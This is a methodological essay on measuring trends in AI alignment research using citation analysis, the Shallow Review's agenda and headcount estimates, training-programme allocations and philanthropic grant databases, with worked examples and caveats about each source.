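A paper count shows how much was published on a topic in a given year, but not whether those papers built on earlier work. Citations can show this because they link new papers to older ones. If fewer papers use a topic's name but papers using another name keep citing its early work, the topic has probably been renamed. If new papers cite none of that early work, either research on the topic has stopped or newcomers have started again from scratch.

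### Citations to a topic's founding papers

The simplest procedure is to pick the papers that started a topic, count the papers that cite them each year, and allow for growth:

*r*(*y*) = *c*(*y*) / *N*(*y*),

where *c* is the number of papers from year *y* that cite at least one founding paper, and *N* is the number of papers that the citing field published that year.

The result depends on which papers count as founding ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four "seed papers" on value alignment, chosen by expert judgement and because each had over 1,000 Google Scholar citations. All four date from 2017 to 2022 and are about learning from human preferences or training language assistants. They suited a study of the dominant approach to value, but counting citations to them would mostly show whether work on RLHF continues, not work on value alignment in general.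 A citation threshold can also exclude topics that faded early, because their founding papers may never have reached 1,000 citations. Choosing founding papers from surveys and reading lists from the topic's early years is safer.

Whether a founding paper's citations are keeping pace depends on the total they are compared with, as it does for a topic's share of papers. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety research grew by 315% over the same period, to 4.15 times its earlier size. If a founding paper's yearly citations tripled in those years, they fell by 28% relative to safety research (3/4.15 = 0.72) but probably rose relative to AI research as a whole.

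### The age of references in new papers

The second procedure starts from new papers and looks at how old their references are. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, applied it to three lines of research on scoring what AI models write. Evaluation metrics measure how good a system's output is, reward models turn similar scores into a training signal, and "LLM-as-a-judge" research asks a language model to do the grading. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers a year from each. For papers published in 2025, the references looked like this:

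| Field | Average age of cited papers | References to papers less than two years old |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metrics | 5.0 years | 46.8% |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 3.8 years | 68.5% |
| Reward models | 3.6 years | 62.2% |

Gehrmann concludes that reward-model research moves quickly and may be overlooking findings from before large language models. But growth alone also makes references younger, because most of the papers available to cite are recent. Suppose a field's output grows by a factor of *G* each year and authors cite the field's existing papers at random. The share of references less than two years old would then be 1 − 1/*G*². That share is 35% at 24% annual growth, the rate for accepted papers in Silva's data, and 77% at the 107% growth of safety papers. Young references are therefore evidence of neglect only if they are younger than the literature available to cite.

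Gehrmann also checked whether the three fields cite one another. The number of papers on Google Scholar that mention "evaluation metric" fell in 2024 and again in 2025, while the other two fields grew fast. The new papers rarely cited the old ones, which suggests that researchers had not just changed their vocabulary. Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning, while references between fields made up less than 10% of the total. Gehrmann identified fields by keywords in titles and abstracts, and warns that the percentages are rough.

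In this case, the citations stopped even though interest in the underlying question, how to score a piece of text, was growing. Researchers who ignored the older work could miss better methods. On a hard test of judging English-to-Chinese translations, a small metric from 2022 scored 86 and the much larger GPT-4o scored 80, though the older metric did far worse on translations into English. Citations can therefore stop because people have forgotten earlier answers, even while they are still working on the question.

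### Clusters of papers that cite one another

The third procedure needs no list of founding papers. Software groups papers that cite one another heavily, and people then work out what each group is about. In February 2022, CSET used this method to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of having a programmer specify it. The researchers worked in four steps:

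1. They took keywords for the three areas from documents summarising safety research, leaving out terms that were too common elsewhere.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers were relevant.

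Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Almost no papers before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, a surge from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% | Steady in the early 2010s, then substantial but less explosive |

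CSET shows growth in charts but gives no growth rates. The relevance figures for reward learning are also uncertain because the study's tables list both 81% and 56% for the same cluster.

Citation clusters can include papers that use none of the keywords, but they can also include papers outside the intended topic. The reward-learning clusters were largely about robots, and their three most cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. CSET found that much of this research aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. Growth in these clusters is therefore weak evidence about RLHF for language models, although both involve learning a reward from people.

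CSET's charts are hard to extend to the present because the clusters they use no longer exist. The clusters came from CSET's Map of Science, and a major update in August 2021, before the study was published, eliminated them. CSET listed the closest replacements. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* then announced a switch to grouping papers by both citations and similar wording, and cautioned that the new clusters don't correspond one-to-one with the old. According to the map's documentation, it is a snapshot and doesn't record how clusters split or merge. A fair comparison over time would have to sort papers from all years with one version of the map.

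ETO's later posts report growth in related areas but don't repeat the comparison of the three topics. *Red-hot topics in AI research*, which used the older map, found that only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters had at least 2,000 recent articles and a growth rating of 90 or more. The 39 included clusters on gender bias in language models and on models that leak their training data. *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, which used the newer map, gives the cluster "Security and Safety of Language Models" a rating of 99.97.

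That rating is a percentile, meaning that the cluster grew faster over three years than all but about 28 of the map's 92,000 clusters. Because ETO ranks clusters against one another, a cluster's rating can fall while its output is still growing, just as a topic's share can.

### When nobody cites the source any more

Citations to a founding paper can also fall because its idea has succeeded. The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so standard that people use it without citing its source. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

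Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured the effect in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* by searching the full text of papers for "catchphrases", terms that almost always refer to one topic. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's founding papers. Across 343 physics topics, founding papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, so a normal citation count missed about half of the credit.

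The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would also cite its founding papers fell by about 20% over 20 years, and it was lower for topics that people mentioned more often. Some of the credit went to reviews and textbooks instead. For three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a work that cited a founding paper. Computer science had hidden citations too, even for a topic as young as deep reinforcement learning.

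Counting mentions as well as citations can help show whether a founding paper is cited less because its method has become common knowledge (incorporation) or because researchers have lost interest in it. Suppose that 100 papers mention a method in its second year and 80 of them cite its founding paper. Eight years later, when the field is five times as large, 500 papers mention the method and 100 cite the founding paper. Relative to the size of the field, citations have fallen by 75%, while mentions have stayed level. If mentions had also fallen by 75%, incorporation would be a poor explanation.

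RLHF is a likely candidate for this effect in alignment because it is now standard practice. Choosing a phrase to search for can take some care. In Meng and colleagues' study, 79% of the founding papers didn't have the catchphrase in their title or abstract, which suggests that other researchers often named the idea later.

### Papers that people discover late

The opposite error is to treat a neglected paper as a dead end. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that people ignore for years and then cite heavily. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a "beauty coefficient" to measure how closely a paper fits this pattern. They draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then add up how far the actual count falls below the line:

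*B* = Σₜ [(*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*m* + *c*₀ − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* = 0 to *m*,

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations *t* years after publication and *m* is the peak year. Dividing by *c*ₜ gives more weight to years with few citations, and the 1 prevents division by zero.

Here is the calculation for an invented paper that peaks in its sixth year:

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
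|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Gap divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3.25 | 0 |

The last row adds up to *B* = 31.25. The gap is largest in year 5, which the method treats as the year of awakening. *B* is zero for a paper whose citations rise in a straight line or peak in the year it appears. A 1951 physics paper that had few citations a year until 1994 has a *B* of 1,722. *B* has no natural cutoff, and *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that users have to choose their own.

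The coefficient *B* needs to be corrected for growth in a field that expands as fast as AI safety. A 2020 paper cited by one in ten of the tracker's safety papers every year would receive about 3, 3, 5, 10, 37 and 74 citations from 2020 to 2025, which gives a *B* of about 14. It would look like a mild case of late discovery, although the share of safety papers citing it never changed. Dividing each year's citations by the growth of the field since 2020 reduces *B* to about zero. The coefficient also doesn't count citations after the peak, so it can't measure a decline.

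Few neglected papers later attract many citations. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identified 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Ke and colleagues object that such figures depend on arbitrary thresholds, and they found a continuous range from ordinary papers to extreme cases of delayed recognition. They also found that papers on the same topic tend to have similar citation histories, so a topic with 50 neglected papers doesn't have 50 independent chances of revival. It is reasonable to expect long-neglected work to stay neglected, but alignment research is too young to have had many chances for a revival after decades.

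### A test case: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five technical problems: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking, overseeing systems when feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from training. A retrospective with the same title on a personal website reports 3,661 Google Scholar citations but doesn't break them down by year. A running total of citations, like LessWrong's tag totals, can't show whether interest has since declined.

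Even a yearly series would mix different kinds of citation. Gehrmann cites the paper twice, both times for the idea of reward hacking, then surveys ways of reducing it. The citations serve partly as a reference for the term, but the survey also continues work on one of the five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also lists the paper in its references, but it studies the research community and doesn't try to solve any of the five problems.

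CSET's clusters suggest that many other citations are of this second kind. "Concrete Problems" was the second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a cluster of 1,268 mostly non-technical papers. It wasn't in any of the eight technical clusters. CSET had dropped "distributional shift", the usual name for the fifth problem, from its keywords because so many areas of machine learning used it. Many people who work on that problem have no particular reason to cite a paper about AI safety.

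To separate passing mentions from continuing work, a researcher can draw random samples of citing papers from an early year and a late year, read the passages that contain the citation, and sort the papers into three groups: those that mention the founding paper as background, those that borrow a definition from it, and those that work on one of the five problems it names. Suppose that yearly citations double from 200 to 400, but the share of citing papers that work on one of these problems drops from 50% to 20%. The number of continuing papers then falls from 100 to 80, even though total citations doubled. Recording which problem each paper works on would also show whether one problem had faded while another grew.

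### Forum posts and slow citations

Citation databases cover forum posts poorly. The Map of Science, for instance, relies on published articles, preprints and conference papers. If a topic's founding work is a series of posts, as with iterated amplification, a standard database may have no entry for that work. Posts also usually cite other work with web links, so a lively Alignment Forum discussion of a paper may add nothing to the paper's citation count.

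Even when a paper cites a post, the reference may be hard to match to that post. *Mind the Gap* cites a 2022 post called "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings" but lists "Alignment Forum" as the author, so a search by the real author's name would miss the citation.

A work that exists in two forms can also have its citations split between them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analysed trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, also appeared as a sequence of forum posts under a shorter title, one post for each section. Someone counting its citations should search for both titles and the web address of every post, then count each citing paper only once.

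Citations take years to arrive, so recent work looks less influential than it will later. ETO advises caution with its map's data for the latest one to two years. The average safety article had 33 citations in ETO's first analysis, which covered 2017 to 2022, and 28 in its second, which covered 2018 to 2023. ETO found an especially large jump in output in 2023, so many articles in the second analysis had little time to collect citations.

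Citation comparisons are fairer when every paper has had the same amount of time to be cited. For example, one can compare the citations that papers from 2020 and papers from 2023 received in their first two years, after adjusting for the growth of the field. Two years is long enough to be informative for reward models, because most references in that area are to papers less than two years old. A longer window is better for slower topics, though it delays the result.

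## Reading landscape reviews and headcounts

Landscape reviews (lists of who is working on what) and headcounts can include a team that has worked on a topic for a year without publishing anything or being cited. The figures in both are harder to compare from year to year than they look, because most of them are guesses and the people who make them have changed their categories and search methods between editions.

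### How the Shallow Reviews are made

The Shallow Review has had three editions. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, covered 2023 and was meant to record which ideas people had abandoned or renamed, because nobody was keeping track. An agenda qualified if the lead author had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He expected the list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims.

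The shallow review seems to have no 2026 edition yet. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* came out on 29 December and the 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November, so a new one wouldn't be due before the end of the year. The team has also considered replacing the annual review with a continuously updated list.

A typical entry briefly summarizes the work, explains how it is supposed to help, names some researchers, estimates the headcount in full-time equivalents (FTE), and lists recent outputs, funders and published critiques. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, describes work that applies simple interpretability tools to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. It names ten people, estimates 30 to 60 FTE and lists three outputs.

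One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, so not everyone listed is a full-time researcher. The entry for "other interpretability" also has an estimate of 30 to 60 FTE, and its first seven names are the same. Adding up the estimates for all the interpretability agendas would therefore count some people twice.

The authors spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and say they specialize in almost none of the agendas. According to *Methodology*, ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft of the 2025 edition, and the team then asked 50 safety researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

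The review still contained some errors. AE Studio, a company listed in it, pointed out that the titles of its three outputs didn't match any real papers or posts, although the links were correct. The critique listed in the company's entry didn't exist, and its link was a placeholder of the kind that language models write. The team had used language models to extract details such as titles, but said that people had written the review itself.

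Corrections can also create false trends. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* changed the estimate for one small theory group from "1-10" to 2, averaged over the year. Anyone comparing the two versions might think the group had shrunk.

### Five agendas in three editions

The table compares five agendas that can be matched by their summaries. The first three columns of figures are FTE estimates, and the question marks are the authors' own. The last two columns count the outputs listed under each agenda.

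| Agenda | FTE, 2023 | FTE, 2024 | FTE, 2025 | Outputs, 2024 | Outputs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | More than 500 | 16 | 18 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 | 5 | 22 |
| Sparse coding | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 | 17 | 44 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 | 5 | 4 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5? and 1?? (two entries) | 10–50 | 10–100 | 3 | 5 |

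Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by training it on feedback about its output, as in RLHF. The estimate of how many people work on it went from "1,000+" to "more than 500" in 2025, but both figures are minimums, and a workforce of 1,200 would fit either. Arb Research adds that its figure is right only "in some sense". Most of these people work in companies' post-training teams, where it is hard to tell who is doing safety work and who is improving the product.

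In 2023 and 2024, the entry for control described only Redwood Research and named only people associated with it. The 2025 entry also names the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lower end of the new range, 5, is below Redwood's own staff estimate for the year before, so the FTE column doesn't show that control grew. The number of outputs is better evidence of growth, since it more than quadrupled.

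Output counts also need correcting, because the whole review got longer. *Methodology* counts about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explains that "we looked harder and the field has grown". It estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have raised the 300 links to 360. Most of the other 440 probably came from the wider search, though researchers may also have published more per person.

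An agenda therefore needed about 2.7 times as many outputs in 2025 to keep its share of the links. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret, had 2.6 times as many. Its share hardly changed, although its estimated staff at least held steady and may have grown tenfold. A rising headcount can also hide a leading team's move away from a method. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's 2025 outputs includes a report on disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, the main tool for sparse coding, in which the company's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority.

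Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, is the only one of the five that appears to have declined on both measures. The ranges are consistent with anything from a doubling (10 to 20) to a fall of 96% (50 to 2). The names are more informative, since the 2024 edition listed eight people and the 2025 edition three, with only Nora Belrose in both. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had started this line of work, had no named successor.

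But some of the work may only have moved to another part of the list. Arb Research puts two papers with "weak-to-strong generalization" in their titles under a different agenda, on using existing models to align later ones. Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, among the eight names in 2024, appear under iterative alignment in 2025. The evidence suggests that the effort under this name shrank and that several of its best-known researchers are now listed elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that people stopped trying to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

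Small agendas can also produce strange figures. "Mild optimisation" means building systems that settle for a good enough result instead of maximising a goal. Its estimated headcount was "2?" in 2023, only a question mark in 2024 and 10–50 in 2025. The 2025 entry names nobody and has four outputs. It would be unwise to call this growth until someone can say who the new people are.

### Entries that moved, merged or disappeared

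*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* explains some of its changes. It renamed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" in order to name things "in ways that the people covered would endorse". It left out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had become a governance organisation and was therefore out of scope.

The 2023 edition had two entries for guaranteed-safe AI, which aims for systems whose outputs come with a proof that they meet a formal safety specification. It expressed the hope that the two would merge, and by 2024 they had. Part of the agenda then separated again. The 2024 entry listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its people, but in 2025 his plan for a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals had its own entry, with 1–10 FTE. Someone comparing only the guaranteed-safe entries would miss the people working on Scientist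 AI.

Merging entries can make headcount appear to fall. In 2023, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* listed activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, under both interpretability (about 15 FTE) and methods for editing models (about 20). A reader suggested combining the entries, and the 2024 edition had a single one with "10+?" FTE. The same people may well have been counted in both 2023 entries, so the apparent fall from 35 FTE to a little over 10 could partly reflect double counting.

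The largest reorganisation came in 2025. Earlier editions had separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them, where "control" meant any way of influencing a model's behaviour, not just the narrower agenda in the table. According to *Methodology*, the team wanted to keep up with changes in the field, so it replaced this division with one between "black-box" work, which deals with a model's behaviour from outside, and "white-box" work, which looks at its internals. The team also grouped agendas less by who led them and more by the kind of solution they offered.

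Activation engineering moved from the controlling section to the white-box section, which Arb Research also labels interpretability. The new estimate for activation engineering was 20–100 FTE, so the move could have added up to 100 FTE to the interpretability total without anyone changing their work. Evaluations had been part of the section on understanding models, but became a separate section in 2025 because there were so many.

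Work on an older idea can continue under headings that don't mention it. Shard theory proposed that an agent's motives consist of many smaller influences, or "shards", and its researchers asked how training could favour the ones friendly to humans. By 2024 the entry was called "(Descendents of) shard theory", with a note that it was "now more of an empirical ML agenda". One of its outputs was gradient routing, a training method that confines particular knowledge to a chosen part of a network. In 2025 shard theory was no longer among the active agendas, and gradient routing was listed under unlearning. A search for the old name would find almost nothing, though at least one shard theory method was still in use. It is harder to tell whether anyone was still asking the original question about motives.

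Chain-of-thought monitoring may be a similar case with a better outcome. It means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to catch misbehaviour. In 2025 it had 17 outputs and 10–100 FTE. The 2023 edition had an entry for "externalised reasoning oversight" at Anthropic, which aimed to make models think aloud so that people could supervise their reasoning. The two are close enough to treat the newer agenda as a successor, but readers would have to compare the summaries to see this, because the titles don't suggest it.

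A missing entry is also weak evidence of decline because the searches are incomplete. The 2024 team looked through conferences and arXiv for work that never appeared on the forums, but the 2025 search was more systematic. It covered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all AI posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An agenda that first appears in 2025 may therefore be one the team had missed before. The arXiv search still can't find academic papers that use none of the three phrases, unless one of the 120 researchers wrote them. *Methodology* cautions that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

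### Counting people by organisation

Stephen McAleese, who co-wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

To get the newer figures, he found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites, estimated each one's staff and added up the results. The lists had 70 technical organisations, a few of them closed, and 45 non-technical ones. He fitted a curve to the technical list and found that full-time-equivalent staff had grown by 21% a year.

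The headline figures suggest that technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold. His 2025 lists give each organisation's founding year, so one can also add up those that already existed in 2022.

| | 2022, estimated at the time | 2022, calculated from the 2025 lists | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTE | 300 | About 400 | About 620 |
| Non-technical FTE | 100 | About 290 | 489 |

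On this calculation, technical staff grew by about 55% and non-technical staff by about 65%, far less than the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work.

The middle column uses each organisation's 2025 staff figure for 2022 as well, because the lists contain only one figure per organisation. Its 2022 totals are therefore too high if organisations have grown since. The original estimates, on the other hand, probably missed organisations that he later found. If so, the true growth in technical staff is between 55% and 100%.

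The same limitation makes the lists unsuitable for tracking topics over time. Each organisation also has only one category for its whole history. For example, OpenAI is in "LLM safety" with a starting year of 2016, two years before it released its first GPT model. If an organisation moved all its staff to a new topic, the list would imply that they had always worked on it.

A single large organisation can change the ranking of topics even within one year. McAleese put Anthropic's 40 FTE under interpretability. Adding up the active organisations in each category gives these totals:

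| Category | FTE | FTE if Anthropic is in LLM safety |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 82 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 100 |
| LLM safety | 82 | 122 |
| AI control | 11 | 11 |

Moving Anthropic between interpretability and LLM safety makes the two categories trade places exactly. Neither category describes the company well, because Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including one for interpretability and one for control. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team, but all 30 of the company's FTE are in the miscellaneous category, which makes up a third of the total. The count of 11 for control covers Redwood Research and one person elsewhere, and leaves out the control researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute.

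A better method would divide each large organisation's staff among its teams. Where team sizes are unknown, one can calculate the totals under the most and least favourable assumptions, as done here for Anthropic, and report a trend only if it holds under both.

One reader, an academic who works on technical safety, said that the headcount covered only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that this would seriously understate the size of the field. Many researchers at universities and elsewhere do safety work without using that label. The academic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "responsible AI" centres in the United States. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field.

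Headcounts can also be too high. The non-technical list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTE, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to risks from advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. MIRI is on the technical list until 2024 and then on the non-technical one. This reflects a real change of direction, and it matters for agent foundations because that was MIRI's category.

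McAleese helped write the 2024 edition of the Shallow Review, so his figures and the review's aren't independent checks on each other. They also measure very different things. The review's estimate for iterative alignment alone is at least 500, while his total for every technical topic is about 620, including only 15 people at OpenAI. Dividing a topic's FTE in one by the total in the other would therefore give a meaningless share.

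### Where training programmes place newcomers

Established researchers tend to stay with their topics, so changes may show up first in what newcomers are taught. The MATS fellowship, which pairs new researchers with mentors, had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors in its Winter 2025 cohort. For that cohort, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research and increased the share of evaluations, oversight and control.

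The change fits an opinion in the 2023 Shallow Review, which said, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had "its share of people by now". The review also called it a good way into the field, with many projects ready for beginners. That may be why a training programme would fill up with interpretability projects unless someone intervened.

Eighty fellows equal about 13% of McAleese's technical headcount, so these decisions can matter a great deal to a small topic. Moving ten percentage points of the cohort from interpretability to control would add eight people to control, where McAleese lists 11.

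MATS's summary of the cohort gives the direction of the shift but no percentages. If the programme grew at the same time, as many people as before may have been learning interpretability despite its smaller share.

The allocation also mostly reflects the views of the people who chose the mentors. For Winter 2025, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for 223 fellows in total, nearly three times as many as MATS took. A new advisory board helped decide which mentors got places. If the board favoured control, the number of control fellows would rise even if no more mentors or applicants wanted to work on it. The topics in all 87 mentor applications would be a better guide to what researchers wanted to work on, and the topics that prospective fellows ranked first would show what newcomers wanted.

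Training places are a fairly early sign of what landscape reviews will later include. The 2025 Shallow Review, which covered work up to that November, already included four papers that MATS lists for the cohort. They were on control, chain-of-thought monitoring and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Someone who knew the cohort's mentors and topics in January could have anticipated some of this work most of a year before the review came out.

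A ten-week project may be the last work a fellow does on a topic. One could check how many stay by comparing each fellow's topic two years later with the one they trained in. If interpretability fellows often moved to evaluations and few moved the other way, counts of training places would understate the shift from interpretability to evaluations.

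## Reading grant databases

Grants pay for much of the safety research done outside companies, and several large funders publish lists of the grants they make. These lists can show how much money an organisation received and when, but they usually give much less information about the research topic.

### What the public records contain

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so most of its published grants carry the old name. Open Philanthropy listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Many grants also had their own page, which gave the grant's length and purpose and sometimes a long explanation of why it was made. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, at least one of these old addresses now leads to a general page about Coefficient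 Giving's funds, so saving copies is wise.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds connected with effective altruism. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025, and anyone can download the list. In August 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will use the same database but leave out private grants.

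The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. That is almost as much as the LTFF granted in its whole existence. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website gathers published donations from many funders. It is useful for finding grants, but it overlaps with the funders' own lists.

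The amount in a grant database may differ from the amount paid. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) lists $923,150 in recommended grants that still had to pass legal and practical checks. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a later payout report, counts 27 LTFF grants worth $1,650,795, but the LTFF expected to get up to $220,000 back. One SFF entry, which Longterm Wiki copied, combines $200,000 with $111,000 of matching pledge funding.

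Published analyses mostly sort grants by broad cause, such as AI or biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned one or two causes to each of the 89 organisations after a review of their websites. Its minimum for AI, $28.2 million, covered only organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI. Its maximum, $30.6 million, added the full amount for every organisation that did some AI work. The same method would suit alignment topics, but the ranges would be much wider because it is harder to tell how a group divides its time between interpretability and control than whether it works on AI.

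According to Longterm Wiki, 68% of Coefficient Giving's 2024 AI safety money went to evaluations and benchmarking. This figure is best used as a lead to check, because the same site puts AI safety giving by Coefficient Giving's main donors at about $336 million since 2011, while the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, counts $400 million in public grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone.

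### From a list of grants to a trend

1. Remove duplicates. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's money, publishes its own list, and the two can disagree. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $6,243,750 for a grant that Open Philanthropy lists at $7,703,750. A program that matched records by amount would count both, for a total of almost $14 million.
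2. Remove regrants, which are grants that one funder makes with another funder's money. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to a fundraising post on the EA Forum. For a study of topics it is better to keep the final grant, because its description is more likely to name the research.
3. Spread each multi-year grant over its length. A grant of *A* dollars for *L* years adds *A*/*L* to each of those years. A long series also needs adjusting for inflation.
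4. Code each grant by topic from its stated purpose. The list of topics needs an "unrestricted" category for general support, which the recipient can spend as it likes, and another for safety grants that name no topic.
5. Report the number of grants and the amount of money separately. By the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s count, Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025 and Manifund, an open funding platform, made 234. Manifund's came to $6 million, or 1.5% of Coefficient Giving's total.
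6. Repeat the calculation without the largest grant to see whether the trend survives.

Regrants are likely to be a particular problem in 2026 data. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's managers planned to give about $0.9 million of their remaining money to the Transformative AI Fund. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders share applications. The same dollars could therefore appear in two funders' lists, and a grant with several backers could appear under each.

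The funder's own categories are a poor substitute for coding grants by topic. Selecting grants by Open Philanthropy's focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would include $13,277,348 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to model trends in AI and computing, which isn't alignment research. It would also miss $2,344,072 for AI fellowships at the research programme ERA, which Open Philanthropy put under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

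Other grant descriptions are specific enough to assign to a topic. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus for operating expenses. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to study how training data and model design affect a model's behaviour in new situations. That purpose is narrow enough to show what kind of research the grants supported, even though they were for operating expenses.

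### Eight grants, coded and spread

The following grants are only a small selection of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. The largest is $30 million to OpenAI (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). Another went to Mila (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017). The other six went to or through MIRI, which has long been associated with agent foundations.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Code |
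|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Unrestricted |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | Unrestricted |
| Mila | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Safety, no topic named |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Unrestricted |
| AI Impacts, via MIRI | June 2018 | $100,000 | 2 years | AI strategy |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Unrestricted |
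| MIRI | February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Unrestricted |
| AI Impacts, via MIRI | November 2020 | $50,000 | Not stated | AI strategy |

A search for MIRI's name would find both grants for AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI risk, but neither paid for MIRI's research. MIRI only passed on the money, according to the descriptions by Open Philanthropy and in Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020).

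The next table leaves out the AI Impacts grants. It divides each remaining grant evenly over calendar years, starting with the year of the award. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Awarded that year | Spread over the grants' length | Spread, without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2017 | 36.15 | 11.85 | 1.85 |
| 2018 | 0 | 11.85 | 1.85 |
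| 2019 | 2.65 | 13.18 | 3.18 |
| 2020 | 7.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| 2021 | 0 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

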